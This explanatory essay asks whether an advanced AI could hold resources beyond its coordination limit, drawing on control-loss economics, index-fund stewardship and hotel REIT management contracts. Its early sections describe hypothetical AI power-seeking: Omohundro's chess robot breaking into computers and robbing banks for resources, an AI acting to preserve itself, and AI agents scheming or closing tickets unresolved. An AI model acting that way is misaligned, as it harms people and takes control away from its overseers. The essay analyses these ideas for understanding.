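# Owning resources without managing them: can an AI hold more than it can control?

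## The argument, and what it means to own without managing

Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with very different final goals would find the same means useful, including resources and power. In this literature, an agent is anything that has goals and acts on them. The claim matters most for advanced AI, because people may build a very capable system without knowing exactly what its goals are. If a system that plays chess and one that looks for new drugs would both do better with more money, energy and computing power, both have a reason to gather them, possibly at other people's expense.

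One objection is that an AI's gathering of resources would slow down by itself, because large holdings are hard to run. Somebody has to work out what every factory, server and field should be doing, with limited attention and information. Past a certain point, called the coordination limit, an agent cannot direct more activities well, so it has little reason to want more of them.

The natural reply is that an owner doesn't have to run what it owns. Many people own shares in companies whose products they couldn't name, and those companies still operate. But other people run them, and they may not do what the owners would want.

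### The exchange in four steps

Put in order, the exchange goes like this:

1. Resources help with most goals, so an advanced AI system would tend to seek more of them, whatever its final goal happens to be.
2. Large holdings are costly to coordinate. At some size the next asset adds less than the trouble of running it, and gathering stops paying.
3. That cost limits how much an agent can operate. It does not limit how much an agent can own, since an owner can hold passive stakes, pay others through markets, or delegate to subordinate systems.
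4. Someone must still run the assets, and whoever does so may have other aims or know things the owner does not. The owner has avoided one loss by accepting another.

No single text seems to contain all four steps, so it is worth knowing who supplied which.

Step 1 goes back to *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), in which the computer scientist Omohundro described several "drives" that would appear in advanced AI systems of any design unless someone explicitly counteracted them. *Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro, 2013) gives the example of a robot whose only goal is to win chess games. Computing power would help it search for moves, and money would buy books and tutors, so even this goal gives it a motive to break into computers and rob banks. The philosopher Nick Bostrom stated the claim in general form in 2012, and Benson-Tilsen and Soares tried to express it mathematically in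 *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*. *How to Count AIs* (2026) adds a reason to expect AI agents to seek more resources than people do. A person can eat only so much, but an AI agent with more compute can run more operations, with longer reasoning and larger swarms of helpers.

Step 2 comes from economists' work on why companies do not grow forever. *Reliable agent engineering should integrate machine-compatible organizational principles* (2025) applies the idea to organisations made of AI agents, where specialisation and pooled resources make work cheaper while the costs of monitoring and coordination rise.

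Step 3 has no obvious author. It relies mainly on a point about where a firm ends, which Canbäck (1997) discusses in *Limits of Firm Size*. One definition puts the boundary where internal planning gives way to market prices. Another puts it where ownership ends, so a holding company with no control over its operating units still counts as one firm. Canbäck lists this as a problem with the definition, but it is the reply's central point. Canbäck also concludes that the number of employees a firm can manage effectively sets its maximum size, and that this number has stayed remarkably stable while companies' assets and value added have grown. That is roughly what one would expect if the limit applies to operating resources but not to owning them, although more machinery per worker would produce the same pattern.

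Step 4 uses agency theory, in which a delegate acts on behalf of a principal. (Economists call the delegate the agent, which is confusing in a discussion of AI agents.) Agency cost is what the principal loses because the delegate has other aims or better information. In 1976, the economists Michael Jensen and William Meckling divided it into what the principal spends on monitoring the delegate, what the delegate spends on reassuring the principal, and the loss that remains despite both.

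*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) argues that an AI delegate has no interests of its own, so it will not shirk or build an empire. It can still fail its principal, because nobody can write an objective down completely. An AI agent told to resolve customers' tickets quickly may close them unresolved. It may also act on information, such as a vendor's web page, that its principal never sees and would have rejected. By contrast, *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) treats scheming by AI agents as a case of the agency loss economists already know. Step 4 holds on either view. Omohundro gives a version of it from the AI's side. He argues that a system could protect itself by making copies or proxies, but would still want to preserve itself, because it would be surer of its own commitment to its goals than of theirs.

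Two philosophers have recently examined step 1. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, defines power as the ability to bring about a wide range of outcomes, or of probabilities over outcomes. If one position offers everything another does and something more, an agent with randomly chosen goals is more likely to pick it. But most real choices involve giving up some abilities to gain others, and Tarsney proves that no measure of power can rank all of an agent's options and still predict what agents with unknown goals will tend to choose. For example, given ten possible outcomes, one option might let an agent rule out any single outcome, leaving the other nine equally likely, while another lets it raise any single outcome's chance to a quarter. An agent that only wants to avoid one outcome would prefer the first option, and an agent that only wants one outcome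 would prefer the second. The choice between owning a little of everything and running one thing thoroughly looks like a similar trade-off, so we can't predict from convergence alone which an AI would choose. Tarsney expects the convergence claim to be more predictive where near-absolute power is within reach.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, distinguishes what would help an agent from what the agent will do. Money would serve many of Thorstad's own goals, but Thorstad would not rob a bank to get it, because other people's welfare matters too. An argument for catastrophe has to show that AI systems would pursue power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity, and Thorstad finds that neither the informal arguments nor the theorems show this. The reply in step 3 doesn't show it either. At most, it shows that more holdings would still be useful after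 an agent had run out of attention.

### How control drains away

Step 2 needs a mechanism, and the classic one comes from the economist Williamson's *Hierarchical Control and Optimum Firm Size* (1967). Williamson defines control as the fraction of a superior's intentions that a subordinate effectively satisfies. Control loss is the remaining fraction, which is lost as instructions are passed down and reports are passed up.

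Williamson relied on psychology experiments by Frederic Bartlett, which van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn (2015) quote at length in *The inevitability and irreversibility of organizational uncontrollability*. Bartlett had people pass stories and pictures along a chain. In one chain, eighteen people redrew a picture of an owl, each working from the previous copy, and the last drawing was recognisably a cat. The participants were often satisfied that they had passed on everything important. So some information is lost even when every subordinate is honest and wants what the boss wants, and the loss is worse when their aims conflict.

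A simplified version of Williamson's model shows what this does to a growing organisation. Suppose each level passes on 90% of the intent it receives, each manager has ten subordinates, and only the people at the bottom produce anything. A worker who carried out the owner's intentions fully would yield 2, and every worker costs 1. With *n* levels below the owner there are 10^n workers, each delivering 0.9^n of what the owner intended, and profit is

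10^n × (2 × 0.9^n − 1)

| Levels below the owner | Workers | Intent that arrives | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 90.0% | 8 |
| 2 | 100 | 81.0% | 62 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 72.9% | 458 |
| 4 | 10,000 | 65.6% | 3,122 |
| 5 | 100,000 | 59.0% | 18,098 |
| 6 | 1,000,000 | 53.1% | 62,882 |
| 7 | 10,000,000 | 47.8% | −434,062 |

Profit peaks at six levels. At the seventh, less than half of the owner's intent reaches the bottom, so each worker yields less than 1 and each of the ten million workers loses the owner a little money.

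The simplification makes large organisations look more profitable than they are, because it leaves out managers' pay. *Incentives in Hierarchies* (Mookherjee, 2009) gives the fuller model, in which wages rise by a fixed ratio at each level up. Even if managers in the example cost only 1 each, like the workers, profit peaks at five levels and the sixth loses money.

The limit is also very sensitive to the 90% figure. In the example, adding levels is worthwhile up to thirteen at 95% and up to sixty-eight at 99%, where the firm would need more workers than the Earth has atoms. In Williamson's model, the limit disappears as control loss goes to zero. This is why it matters so much whether AI delegates, such as copies of the owner, would pass intent along more faithfully than people do. Mookherjee points out that Williamson assumed the rate of loss rather than deriving it.

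Economists have since tried to derive it, with mixed results. In *Organizational Diseconomies of Scale*, McAfee and McMillan (1990) start from managers who know more about the firm than its owner and can use that knowledge to get extra pay. The owner can recover some of that pay only by distorting what people earn. The damage from this distortion depends partly on the length of the hierarchy, so the firm's size has a limit.

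Calvo and Wellisz (1978), in *Supervision, Loss of Control, and the Optimum Size of the Firm*, modeled a firm whose workers may shirk. In their model, which Mookherjee sets out, supervisors check on workers and the firm docks the pay of anyone they catch idling. If workers cannot tell when they are being watched, the firm has no size limit. The proof repeats the same arrangement at every level. Suppose an owner can profitably supervise ten workers. The owner instead hires ten supervisors, on the same pay and with the same chance of being checked, so they work as hard as the workers would have. Each of them supervises ten people on those terms, and so on down. As long as the one-level firm earned the owner more than working alone would have, every added level raises profit.

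The trick fails if workers know exactly when someone is watching, because they will work only during those hours. Every hour of work then requires an hour of watching, and someone must watch the watcher for that hour too. To get a hundred people to work half the week, the owner would personally have to do fifty weeks' worth of supervision every week.

Researchers disagree about how far to trust the unlimited case. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn say that a 1981 paper by Camacho and White refuted it mathematically. Decades after that paper, Mookherjee presents the result as sound and reports that it holds under several more realistic variations, though collusion between supervisors and the people they supervise can bring a limit back. Mookherjee's outline of the proof seems to hold on its own assumptions, but those assumptions concern only effort. Surprise checks can stop a worker from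 idling, but they don't help when a worker is diligently doing the wrong task. So step 2 stands with a condition: large organisations lose control to the extent that messages degrade or delegates can predict when someone will check.

### Wide holdings and long chains

A passive stake is a share in an asset whose holder receives returns but does not direct the asset's daily use. Williamson's calculation does not apply to holding many passive stakes, because their losses do not compound as the losses in his calculation do.

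Suppose an owner has a thousand separate holdings of equal size, and whoever runs each one wastes or pockets 10% of its return. The owner loses 10% of the total return. With two thousand holdings the loss would still be 10%, because each manager affects only the holding they run.

In the table above, a million workers in a single six-level organisation earn their owner 62,882. If the same workers were split into a thousand independent three-level firms of a thousand workers each, each firm would earn 458, or 458,000 in all. A passive owner would receive 412,200 of that after a 10% leak, and the leak would have to exceed 86% before merging the firms earned the owner more. The example ignores any gains from the firms working together, which are large in some industries. Each firm still delivers only 72.9% of what its own head intended, but buying more firms doesn't increase that control loss.

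In a chain of intermediaries, however, losses compound. If three intermediaries stand between the owner and a single asset, and each takes 10% of what passes through, the owner receives 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 72.9%. Ten intermediaries would leave about 35%. *Post-AGI Economies* (2026) treats chains of AI delegates similarly. Where a delegate's objective differs from its principal's welfare, the price the principal pays has to include an agency cost. So an owner can add holdings almost indefinitely at a constant rate of loss, but only while the chain to each holding stays short. An owner who has too many holdings to look after and appoints someone to do it adds a link to every chain.

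The thousand holdings also have to be separate in practice. If one manager runs them all, or one government could seize them all, the average leak is a poor measure of the danger.

### The right to the money and the right to decide

Ownership combines two kinds of rights that can be separated. Cash-flow rights are the rights to receive what an asset earns. Residual control rights are the rights to decide how the asset is used when no contract or law specifies this.

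The word "residual" is there because no contract covers everything. Suppose a warehouse lease fixes the rent, the term and who pays for repairs. Then a phone company asks to put a mast on the roof, which the lease doesn't cover. Whoever gets to decide on the request has the residual control right, even if someone else collects the rent. An ordinary share carries a little control and a little income, through a vote and a dividend, while a non-voting share carries only the dividend. A trustee has control without the income, making decisions about property whose income goes to another person.

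This distinction matters to the argument about AI because it determines what kind of resource a passive stake is. Cash-flow rights would be enough for Omohundro's chess robot, which could spend its dividends on chess books and tutors, provided that someone was willing to sell. But an agent whose goal requires a particular factory to make a particular thing, or to stop making it, needs the right to decide what the factory does. Income would achieve that goal only if the factory's controllers accepted the agent's money.

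An owner can also hold control rights without using them. Unused rights have option value, which is the value of being able to act later if it becomes worthwhile, even though from outside the owner looks the same as one with no control rights. Suppose that directing a company takes attention worth 30 a year. In nine years out of ten, the owner's involvement would add only 10. In the tenth, when there is a crisis or an opportunity, it would add 130. An owner who directs the company every year loses 8 a year on average, and one who never does breaks even. An owner who steps in only in the tenth year gains 100 that year, or 10 a year on average, so the option is worth 10 a year.

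The right to sell works similarly. An owner who cannot improve a failing company may be able to sell it to someone who can, and then use the proceeds for whatever the owner's goal now requires. The right to sell also brings a stake close to the case where Tarsney's result is firmest, in which the owner can always ignore a holding without loss, so the holding removes no options and may add some.

That "if" is a somewhat demanding condition. The owner in the example has to pay some attention during the other nine years to notice that the tenth has come, and managers who like being left alone have reason to keep quiet about it. The control right must still work after years of disuse. To sell, the owner needs a buyer who trusts that the claim is good.

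### Three routes, four questions

There are three ways for an owner to use more resources than it can manage. The simplest is to hold a passive stake. Index funds, which hold small stakes in thousands of companies, are the purest example.

A second is to own less and buy more. In Canbäck's summary, the economist Ronald Coase argued in 1937 that a firm stops growing when organising one more transaction internally costs more than carrying it out through the market. Beyond that point, the firm can still pay others to get things done. Canbäck counts about 110,000 direct employees at Toyota in the 1990s, and around a million people in its sphere of influence, including suppliers and partners. The buyer does not have to manage the supplier's staff, but gets only what the contract specifies and has to bargain again for anything else.

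An owner who delegates keeps the assets and gives the decisions to a subordinate. Mookherjee notes that, in the standard theory, an owner with unlimited capacity would have no use for managers, since everyone could report directly to the owner, who would make every decision at least as well. Owners delegate because they have hit the coordination limit, so they delegate when they are least able to check the results.

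Whichever route an owner takes, four questions bring out whether the loss has gone or has only moved:

1. How much attention does a holding cost the owner? An hour a year is trivial for one company and half a working year for a thousand.
2. What can the owner make it do? The answer may be anything from "whatever the owner likes" to "pay a dividend, if the managers declare one".
3. How much of the return leaks away, through fees, waste or a delegate's own projects, and does the leak multiply along a chain?
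4. Who could take the claim? Economists call such a taking expropriation, and the taker may be a manager, another shareholder or a state.

The answers conflict. An owner who spends almost no attention on a holding tends to learn late that some of the return is being lost or that someone else has taken control, and finding out sooner requires more attention.

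## Index funds: small stakes in thousands of companies

An index is a list of companies with a weight for each. The S&P 500 covers about 500 large American companies and weights them by market value. An index fund buys everything on the list in the same proportions and then trades little. If a company makes up 6% of the index, a fund with $100 million holds $6 million of its shares. When that company's share price rises, its weight goes up equally in the index and in the fund, so the fund doesn't have to trade. The fund's manager trades when investors put money in or take it out, and when the index provider adds or drops a company.

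Nobody at the fund needs an opinion about any of these companies. Investors who study companies set the share prices by buying and selling, and the index provider keeps the list up to date, which would be harder in an economy that changed very fast. Each new holding adds one line to a file, and the same software handles ten thousand lines about as easily as five hundred.

Shares also carry votes on who sits on the board, what executives earn, whether to merge, and whatever other shareholders propose. Most shareholders vote by proxy, authorising someone to cast their votes at a meeting they don't attend. An index fund legally owns its shares, but the company that manages the fund decides how to vote them, usually through one central team for all its funds. The people whose savings are in the fund have the cash-flow rights, meaning they get the dividends and price gains, while the manager keeps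 only a fee.

BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, all American managers, dominate the index fund business. *Index Funds and the Future of Corporate Governance* (Bebchuk and Hirst, 2019) estimates that together they cast about 25% of the votes at S&P 500 companies, and projects that their share could reach 40% within two decades. A later estimate is closer to 30%, because the three vote almost all their shares while individual investors vote fewer than a third of theirs.

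### Four days a year for a billion dollars

Fund managers use the word "stewardship" for reading what companies publish, talking to their executives and deciding how to vote. To estimate how much stewardship each company gets, Bebchuk and Hirst divided the working time of each manager's stewardship team among the companies that manager held. They assumed that staff worked 250 days a year, with no holidays, training or paperwork, and cost $300,000 each. Both assumptions probably make the effort look larger than it was. For the American stakes, they also assumed that the teams spent three-quarters of their time on American companies, with more time on bigger stakes.

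| | BlackRock | Vanguard | State Street |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stewardship staff | 45 | 21 | 12 |
| Companies held worldwide | 11,246 | 13,225 | 12,191 |
| Working days a year per company | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| Working days a year per $1 billion US stake | 3.97 | 1.58 | 1.79 |
| Cost a year per $1 billion US stake | $4,762 | $1,895 | $2,147 |
| Stewardship cost as a share of fees | 0.15% | 0.18% | 0.14% |

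These figures are from 2019, and the teams were growing. BlackRock's had 20 people in 2014, and in 2018 its chief executive planned to double it within three years. But even if BlackRock had tripled its 2019 team and share prices had not changed, a billion-dollar stake would get only twelve days of staff time a year. One company's annual report, pay arrangements and shareholder proposals run to hundreds of pages.

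So each additional holding needs almost no extra attention from the manager. If Vanguard added a thousand companies, the same 21 people would spend less time on each. Vanguard can hold thirteen thousand companies because it has mostly given up on directing them. In 2018 it had direct discussions with about 700, or roughly one in twenty.

Bebchuk and Hirst think this is far too little, and they blame the way fund managers earn their money. Suppose a fund has a $1 billion stake in a company, and better stewardship would raise the company's value by 0.1%. The fund's investors would gain $1 million, so if the decision were theirs, they would spend up to that much on stewardship. A manager who keeps 1% of the fund's value as a fee would gain only $10,000 and would spend no more than that. Most index funds charge much less than 1%, which makes the incentive even weaker. Rival funds that track the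 same index get the same improvement without spending anything, so the spending doesn't win customers either.

They also argue that fund managers have reasons to side with company executives, who may buy other services from them, such as running staff retirement plans. Between 2012 and 2018, the three voted against executives' pay packages less than half as often as the largest stock-picking managers did, according to Harvard Magazine's *Passive Corporate Governance*.

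Other legal scholars are less worried. Jill Fisch, Assaf Hamdani and Steven Davidoff Solomon argue that a big manager can study an issue once and apply the answer to thousands of companies. Bebchuk and Hirst reply that good decisions also depend on facts about each company, and they cite a study in which the five largest fund families opened the governance filings of only 29% of the companies they held.

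Both sides have a point, because they are talking about different kinds of decision. Whether all directors should stand for election every year is a question one team can answer for every company. Most S&P 500 companies now hold such elections, after years of shareholder proposals of a kind that these managers tend to support. But a team can't judge whether a particular chief executive is any good by spending a day a year on the company.

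### The Exxon vote

In May 2021, the three managers voted against the leadership of ExxonMobil, one of the largest companies in the world. Engine No. 1, a hedge fund with a tiny stake in ExxonMobil, had argued that the company needed a credible plan for the move away from fossil fuels, and put up four candidates for its board. *US SEC will not pursue charges against climate group* (Prentice and Kerber, 2026) reports that BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street all backed some of them. Three of the candidates won seats on the twelve-member board.

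If index fund managers hold a quarter of the votes and all vote the same way, the other side needs two-thirds of the remaining votes to win. Their votes can also save a board. At the chemicals company DuPont in 2015, they sided with management against the activist fund Trian, which lost even though it had won a majority of the other investors' votes.

But none of the three started the Exxon campaign. Engine No. 1 found the candidates and made the case for them, and a non-profit called Ceres rallied other investors. Ceres also helps to run Climate Action 100+, a coalition of pension funds and asset managers that presses large emitters of greenhouse gases to change. *SEC's Closed Climate Probe Has Lessons for Asset Managers* (Hunter, 2026) describes how the coalition flagged votes it considered important. In April 2021 the coalition changed its rules so that it could flag director elections,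 and then flagged Exxon's. BlackRock and State Street were members, but Vanguard was not. After the vote, the head of Ceres emailed BlackRock: "Your votes helped to change the course of history."

The index funds also voted on another proposal on the ballot that someone else had written. BNP Paribas Asset Management proposed that Exxon report each year on whether its lobbying fitted the goals of the Paris climate agreement. Skadden's *What the Exxon Mobil Shareholder Votes Mean* (2021) gives a preliminary count of 63.8% in favour.

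So a passive owner can replace some of a company's directors if another shareholder does the work first. That is influence rather than control, since the other nine directors could still outvote the new three. The weakness in the earlier example of an owner who steps in one year in ten was that somebody had to notice when that year came. Activists do this for index funds at no charge, but in return they choose the company, the timing and the candidates.

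Relying on activist investors suits an owner who wants what most shareholders want, usually a higher share price. An owner with unusual aims, as an AI system might have, could wait indefinitely for an activist who shared them. It could start its own campaigns, but that would take the attention it had hoped to save. Size is also a problem, because index funds rely on other investors to set prices and on activists to find badly run companies. An owner that held most of the economy would have few other investors left to rely on.

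### Staying on the short form

American law also makes it burdensome for a large owner to do more than vote. An investor who owns more than 5% of a listed company must disclose the stake. One who does not intend to change or influence control can use a short form, Schedule 13G. An investor who does seek control must file Schedule 13D, which covers the investor's plans as well as its holdings and brings much heavier disclosure afterwards. Investors who together own more than 5% and agree to vote together count as a group and must also file a 13D.

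Bebchuk and Hirst counted 1,118 stakes of 5% or more that the three managers held in S&P 500 companies in 2017, or about 370 per manager. If each manager had to explain its plans for 370 companies and keep those explanations up to date, it would need much more than a day a year for each company. The short disclosure form, which doesn't require these explanations, is open only to owners who don't try to gain or influence control, and it helps keep the costs of wide ownership low.

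In February 2025, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, made it harder for managers to keep the short form while pushing companies to change their environmental or social policies (Almazora, 2026, *SEC spares fund giants charges but warns on Exxon climate campaign*). BlackRock and Vanguard then held fewer meetings with companies for a while. In September 2026, the SEC clarified that routine discussions would not disqualify a manager from using the short form.

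A month later it returned to Exxon. After investigating for about a year, the SEC published a report on whether members of Climate Action 100+ had acted as a group without disclosing it. The agency found no violations and brought no charges, but expressed "serious concerns" about some managers' conduct. An SEC official told the Financial Times that those involved "came very close to not being passive".

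The SEC's reasoning matters more for the future than the lack of charges. As Hunter explains it, investors can form a group without any explicit agreement. If a coalition singles out an election and its members lobby each other and then vote the same way, that could be circumstantial evidence of an agreement. Investors may still vote the same way if they decide independently. When BlackRock joined, it declared that it kept sole discretion over its votes, but in the SEC's view such a declaration counts only if the manager acts accordingly. Even if no group forms, a manager can risk losing the right to file the short form by joining a coalition that pushes specific policies at specific companies.

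BlackRock largely stepped back from the coalition in early 2024, and State Street left at the same time. The three can still vote against any board they like, but a manager with 8% of a company can't win a vote alone, and working with other shareholders has become riskier.

In September 2026 the SEC also proposed dropping the federal rule on shareholder proposals, such as the one on Exxon's lobbying, and leaving them to state law and companies' own governing documents (*Rescission of Rule 14a-8’s Federal Regulation of Shareholder Proposals*, 2026). If the SEC adopts the change, passive owners may have fewer proposals from other shareholders to vote on.

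### Votes that nobody has to cast

Until recently, most managers believed that they had to vote on everything. In the speech *(Re)Empowering Fiduciaries in Proxy Voting*, Daly (2026), who heads the SEC division that oversees fund managers, traces this belief to a 1988 letter in which the Department of Labor treated voting as part of a pension manager's duty to savers. The SEC wrote a similar principle into a rule in 2003, and over time "we will vote all proxies" became nearly universal. This created business for proxy advisers such as ISS and Glass Lewis, which sell research and voting recommendations. Daly complains that they influence companies without having to own a share. They also add another delegate between the saver and the company, although the three big managers insist that they decide for themselves how to vote.

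In December 2026, the SEC's *Supplement to Commission Guidance Regarding Proxy Voting Responsibilities of Investment Advisers* confirmed that a manager does not have to take on voting. With the informed consent of a client, which can be an index fund, the manager can agree never to vote, always to abstain, or to vote only on certain matters, such as mergers and contested board elections. If no index funds took part, about 3% of meetings would have too few votes present to be valid, according to a working paper the SEC cites.

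*SEC says proxy voting is optional for advisers with passive clients* (Almazora, 2026) describes two other arrangements that the SEC now accepts. One is mirror voting, in which the manager votes the fund's shares in the same proportions as the other shareholders. If they split 60 to 40, so do the fund's shares, and the result doesn't change. The other shareholders who vote therefore decide how the fund's shares are cast, so the method is less neutral than it sounds. If the big managers had mirrored the other shareholders at DuPont, Trian would presumably have won.

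The other arrangement is pass-through voting. The fund's investors state their preferences or choose from a list of voting policies, and the manager divides the fund's votes accordingly. More than 900 funds offered it in the year to June 2026, up from about 400 a year earlier.

Vanguard (2026) reports that 507,000 investors with $151 billion took part in its scheme that year, up from 82,000 investors. Their holdings were less than 4% of the roughly $4 trillion eligible. Weighted by assets, 38% of the choices were for a policy of siding with the company's board and 28% were for Vanguard's own policy, so the owners of about two-thirds of the participating assets left the decisions to the board or to Vanguard.

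Choosing a policy is a quick way to use control rights, since it takes a few minutes and covers thousands of votes. It works best for general preferences, such as how much weight to give to climate change. Whoever applies the policy still has to make specific judgments, such as which of two oil executives would make the better director.

### When rivals share their owners

Index funds may also affect companies without casting a vote. A fund that owns one airline usually owns its rivals too. Suppose one airline could earn 10 more by cutting its fares, while its rival would lose 15. A shareholder in the first airline alone would want the cut, but a shareholder with the same percentage of both would lose money from it and oppose it. Economists call this overlap in shareholders common ownership, and they disagree about whether it raises prices.

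In 2018, the economists José Azar, Martin Schmalz and Isabel Tecu reported that fares on the average American route were 3% to 7% higher than if the airlines had had separate owners. They started with the usual index of market concentration, which adds up the squares of companies' market shares. A route split evenly between two airlines scores 50² + 50² = 5,000, and a monopoly scores 100² = 10,000. They added a term for overlapping owners. If the two airlines had identical shareholders, that term would add 5,000, and the route would score the same as a monopoly.

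They followed the same routes over time and found that fares tended to rise when the overlap term rose. Something else in the airline business could have affected both, so they also looked at BlackRock's 2009 purchase of another manager, Barclays Global Investors. The deal changed who owned the airlines for reasons unrelated to the airline business.

But the overlap term contains market shares as well as ownership, and market shares move with fares for many reasons. In 2022, Patrick Dennis, Kristopher Gerardi and Carola Schenone separated the two and found that the correlation came from the market shares, not from ownership. In 2017, Pauline Kennedy and colleagues had replaced the index with an economic model of how airlines set fares, and they too found no evidence that common ownership raised prices.

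For airlines, the critics seem to have the better case. It is also hard to see how the funds would have told airlines not to compete on price, since their teams have only a day a year for each company. But even without being told, executives may feel less pressure to start a price war if few of their company's large shareholders would gain from one. That would be an unusual kind of power, because the owners would have it without monitoring the company and couldn't direct it toward a particular goal.

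### Leaks and takers

The fee is the visible loss from an investor's return. Dividing Bebchuk and Hirst's estimates of each manager's fees by the value of the shares it managed gives about 0.3% a year for BlackRock, 0.17% for State Street and 0.09% for Vanguard. Over thirty years, 0.09% a year costs an investor a little under 3% of the final sum, and 0.3% costs nearly 9%. A manager can charge the same percentage whether the fund holds five hundred companies or five thousand, so this loss does not grow with the number of holdings.

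Nobody has a good figure for the larger loss, which is the extra money the companies would have earned if their owners had watched them more closely. The saver relies on company executives to run the business and on the fund manager to watch the executives, and both can fall short. If better stewardship would raise the value of a $1 billion stake by 0.1%, the missing $1 million is about two hundred times what BlackRock spent on watching a stake of that size. The two camps of legal scholars disagree about whether more watching would produce such gains.

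A company's executives or a dominant shareholder could drain value from it, and an index fund could not respond by selling its shares, because it has to hold whatever is in the index. The fund therefore lacks one of the main protections that other shareholders have, and relies on spreading its money across many companies instead. If a fund held a thousand companies of equal size and fraud destroyed one of them, the fund would lose 0.1% of its value.

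Spreading money across many companies does not protect an investor if the law fails at all of them at once, as it did for minority shareholders in Russia in the 1990s. In the United States, the law has protected dividends well, and recent pressure has been on voting rights. Seizing dividends would anger tens of millions of savers, but a government that makes votes harder to use can expect far fewer complaints, because most of those savers have never tried to vote their shares.

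## Hotel owners who must hire someone else to run their hotels

An index fund buys into companies that already have managers, but someone who buys a hotel has to find people to set room prices, hire cooks and deal with a burst pipe at night. Many owners hire a hotel company to do all of this under a long contract.

Host Hotels & Resorts, an American company, does this on a large scale. In Host Hotels & Resorts' *Form 10-K* (2026), its annual report to regulators, it counts 76 hotels with about 41,700 rooms, most of them expensive, in places such as New York, San Diego and Maui. Its hotels took in about $6 billion in 2025. Host has 162 employees, or about two per hotel, and none of them runs one. (Host technically also employs the staff of three hotels in Brazil, but they answer to the manager there.)

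### Why Host may not run a hotel

Host can't run its hotels because of how it pays tax. It is a real estate investment trust, or REIT, a type of company that owns property and pays out at least 90% of its taxable income as dividends. In return, it owes little or no corporate tax on that income. Congress meant this tax treatment for property investors, so the law restricts where a REIT's money can come from. GovInfo's *Title 26—Internal Revenue Code* requires at least 75% of gross income to come from rent, mortgage interest, property sales and a few similar sources, and at least 95% to come from those plus dividends and other interest. Payments from hotel guests don't count as rent.

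A REIT can instead lease the hotel to a company that pays rent for it. But rent from a company in which the REIT owns 10% or more doesn't normally count either, as EY (2008) explains. So hotel REITs used to lease to outsiders, who kept whatever the hotel earned above the rent. In December 1999, according to the amendment notes in Counsel Stack's *Definition of real estate investment trust*, Congress added an exception for hotels. It works like this:

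1. The REIT leases the hotel to a subsidiary that it owns, at a market rent.
2. The subsidiary collects the hotel's revenue, pays its costs and the rent, and owes corporate tax on any profit left over.
3. An independent company manages the hotel for the subsidiary in return for a fee.

The subsidiary may not manage the hotel itself (The Tax Adviser, *Eligible Independent Contractor Treated as Managing Hotel on Behalf of REIT*, 2012). The manager must be in the business of running hotels for unrelated owners. Lawyers copy such conditions into the management contracts. In one of Law Insider's *Qualified Lodging Facility Sample Clauses*, the manager promises not to own more than 35% of the REIT's shares or to allow gambling at the hotel.

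So Host's use of managers is no evidence that hiring them works better than running hotels directly. A fair test would compare similar hotels run each way, and all of Host's are run by hired managers. But owners who are free to run their own hotels, such as insurance companies, often hire managers too, so many of them presumably think the fees are worth paying.

### What Host can and cannot decide

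Marriott, Hyatt and other owners of hotel brands manage 89% of Host's rooms. Their contracts have initial terms of 10 to 50 years, and some let the manager renew. The manager has exclusive authority over the hotel's daily business. It sets room rates, buys supplies and employs the staff. Host can make recommendations, but the manager doesn't have to follow them.

Host pays for nearly everything. It supplies the working capital, the linen and the furniture, and typically 4% to 5% of each hotel's revenue goes into a reserve to replace what wears out. When hotels ran short of cash during the Covid pandemic, Host had to provide more.

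In exchange, Host can generally approve or reject the manager's annual budgets for furniture, repairs and larger building work. It also has some approval rights over other budgets and large leases, and the manager needs its consent to settle most legal claims above $150,000. But Host can't tell the manager what to charge for a room.

Dismissing a manager is harder. Most of Host Hotels & Resorts' contracts allow it for poor performance, but typically only if, for two years in a row, the hotel earns less than a set return on Host's investment and its revenue per available room falls short of a level based on competing hotels. Requiring both failures protects the manager from blame for a recession, which would hurt every hotel in town. It also protects a manager who fills the rooms but wastes money, since that hotel would pass the revenue test. A manager who fails both tests can usually keep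 the contract by paying Host the shortfall. Host has also sometimes given up its right to dismiss a manager in exchange for cash or better terms.

### Paying for revenue

The manager usually earns two fees. The base fee is generally 2% to 3% of the hotel's revenue. The incentive fee is typically 10% to 20% of operating profit, and the manager earns it only after Host has received an agreed return on its investment. In 2025 Host paid $262 million in management fees, about 4% of revenue and about 13% of what the hotels earned before fees, interest, tax and depreciation.

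A fee on revenue gives the manager a reason to spend too much. Suppose a manager who earns a 3% base fee can spend $100 of the owner's money on advertising that will bring in $90 of extra revenue. The manager gains $2.70, and the owner loses $12.70, which is the $10 shortfall plus the fee. This can happen even when the manager is diligent and honest. An AI agent that buys services from another agent on the same terms would have the same problem.

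The incentive fee helps, but at the usual rates it doesn't quite solve the problem. Suppose the manager also gets 15% of profit. The advertising cuts profit by 12.7, so the incentive fee falls by 1.9, and the manager still gains 0.8. The incentive fee would have to exceed 21% of profit before this manager lost money on the advertising. In a year when the hotel earns too little to give Host its agreed return, the manager gets no incentive fee with or without the advertising, so it keeps the full 2.7.

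The table shows the gap between the two sides by giving each side's break-even point, the extra revenue per 100 spent above which that side gains.

| Manager's fees | Manager gains above | Owner gains above |
|---|---|---|
| 3% of revenue only | 0 | 103 |
| 3% of revenue and 10% of profit | 79 | 103 |
| 3% of revenue and 15% of profit | 85 | 103 |
| 3% of revenue and 20% of profit | 89 | 103 |

Host could refuse the advertising when it reviews the budget, but it would have to recognise a bad idea in a document written by people who know the hotel better. Its main advantage is that it can compare 76 hotels. Host's analysts can see if one of them spends twice as much as similar hotels to get the same bookings. They are much less likely to notice waste that all the managers share.

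### Surcharges the owner could not see

Host at least knows what fees it has agreed to pay, but the owners of the Sheraton Washington, a hotel in Washington, D.C., went to court over payments that their bills didn't show. The insurer John Hancock and its partners had hired Sheraton to manage the hotel in 1979. The appeals judge McKee explained in *2660 Woodley Road Joint Venture v. ITT Sheraton Corporation* (2004) that Sheraton negotiated bulk discounts with suppliers, then made them add a surcharge to the prices they charged the hotel and pass the money to Sheraton. Sheraton argued that the surcharges recovered the cost of buying centrally, which the contract entitled it to do.

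The contract ended in 1993 after a falling-out, and the owners later sued. In December 1999 a jury decided most of the main claims in their favour, a verdict that shook the hotel industry, according to Mondaq's *The Woodley Road Appeal* (2004). The trial court's judgment was for $31.5 million.

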